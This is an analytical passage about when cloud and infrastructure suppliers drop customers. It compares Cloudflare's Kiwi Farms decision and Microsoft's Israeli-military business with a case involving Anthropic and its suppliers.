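Suppliers sometimes hold on to small customers too. In August 2022, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, publicly defended its decision to keep serving the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, although the forum cannot have mattered to its profits. It reversed the decision three days later, saying that threats on the site had become more dangerous. Microsoft likewise resisted its employees' demands over its business with the Israeli military for more than a year before it disabled any services. Providers must have ignored complaints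 about minor customers in many other cases that newspapers didn't report, so the famous cut-offs probably make providers look more willing to act than they are.

Anthropic's case differs from the cut-offs in nearly every way that could matter. Anthropic was larger, its suppliers owned shares in it, and it had broken no terms of service. The demand was also unlawful and unrelated to any harm Anthropic was causing. Because this is the only case of its kind, comparing it with the cut-offs can't show which of these differences explains the different outcome.

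These cases show only that cloud providers have cut off customers without being ordered to when they believed the customer had broken their terms and the customer provided a negligible part of their revenue. They did so within days or weeks. None of the suppliers had to decide whether to grant a lawful, well-founded request to stop serving a customer as large as OpenAI is for Microsoft.
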